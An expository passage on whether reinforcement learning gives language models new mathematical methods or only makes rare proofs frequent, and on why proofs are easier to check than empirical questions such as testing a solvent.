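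A base model may be able to find a proof but do so very rarely. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one proof in 1,000 tries, and a checker can pick it out. Reinforcement learning could then make the model succeed almost every time without teaching it much mathematics. Or it could teach the model methods that the base model would almost never have produced. Researchers could distinguish these cases by giving the base model and its reinforcement-trained version the same checker and a very large number of attempts. If the base model eventually solved nearly all the same problems, text prediction probably supplied most of the ability.

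Mathematics also differs from the subjects that Sutton has in mind. He told Patel that finding a proof means working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". A proof follows from axioms that are already in the text, so a model needs no new observations to find it. Reasoning from a textbook cannot settle a question about a new solvent if the answer depends on a property that nobody has measured. Reinforcement learning can help there too, but somebody has to run experiments to check the model's answers, and testing a solvent in a laboratory takes much longer than checking a proof on a computer.
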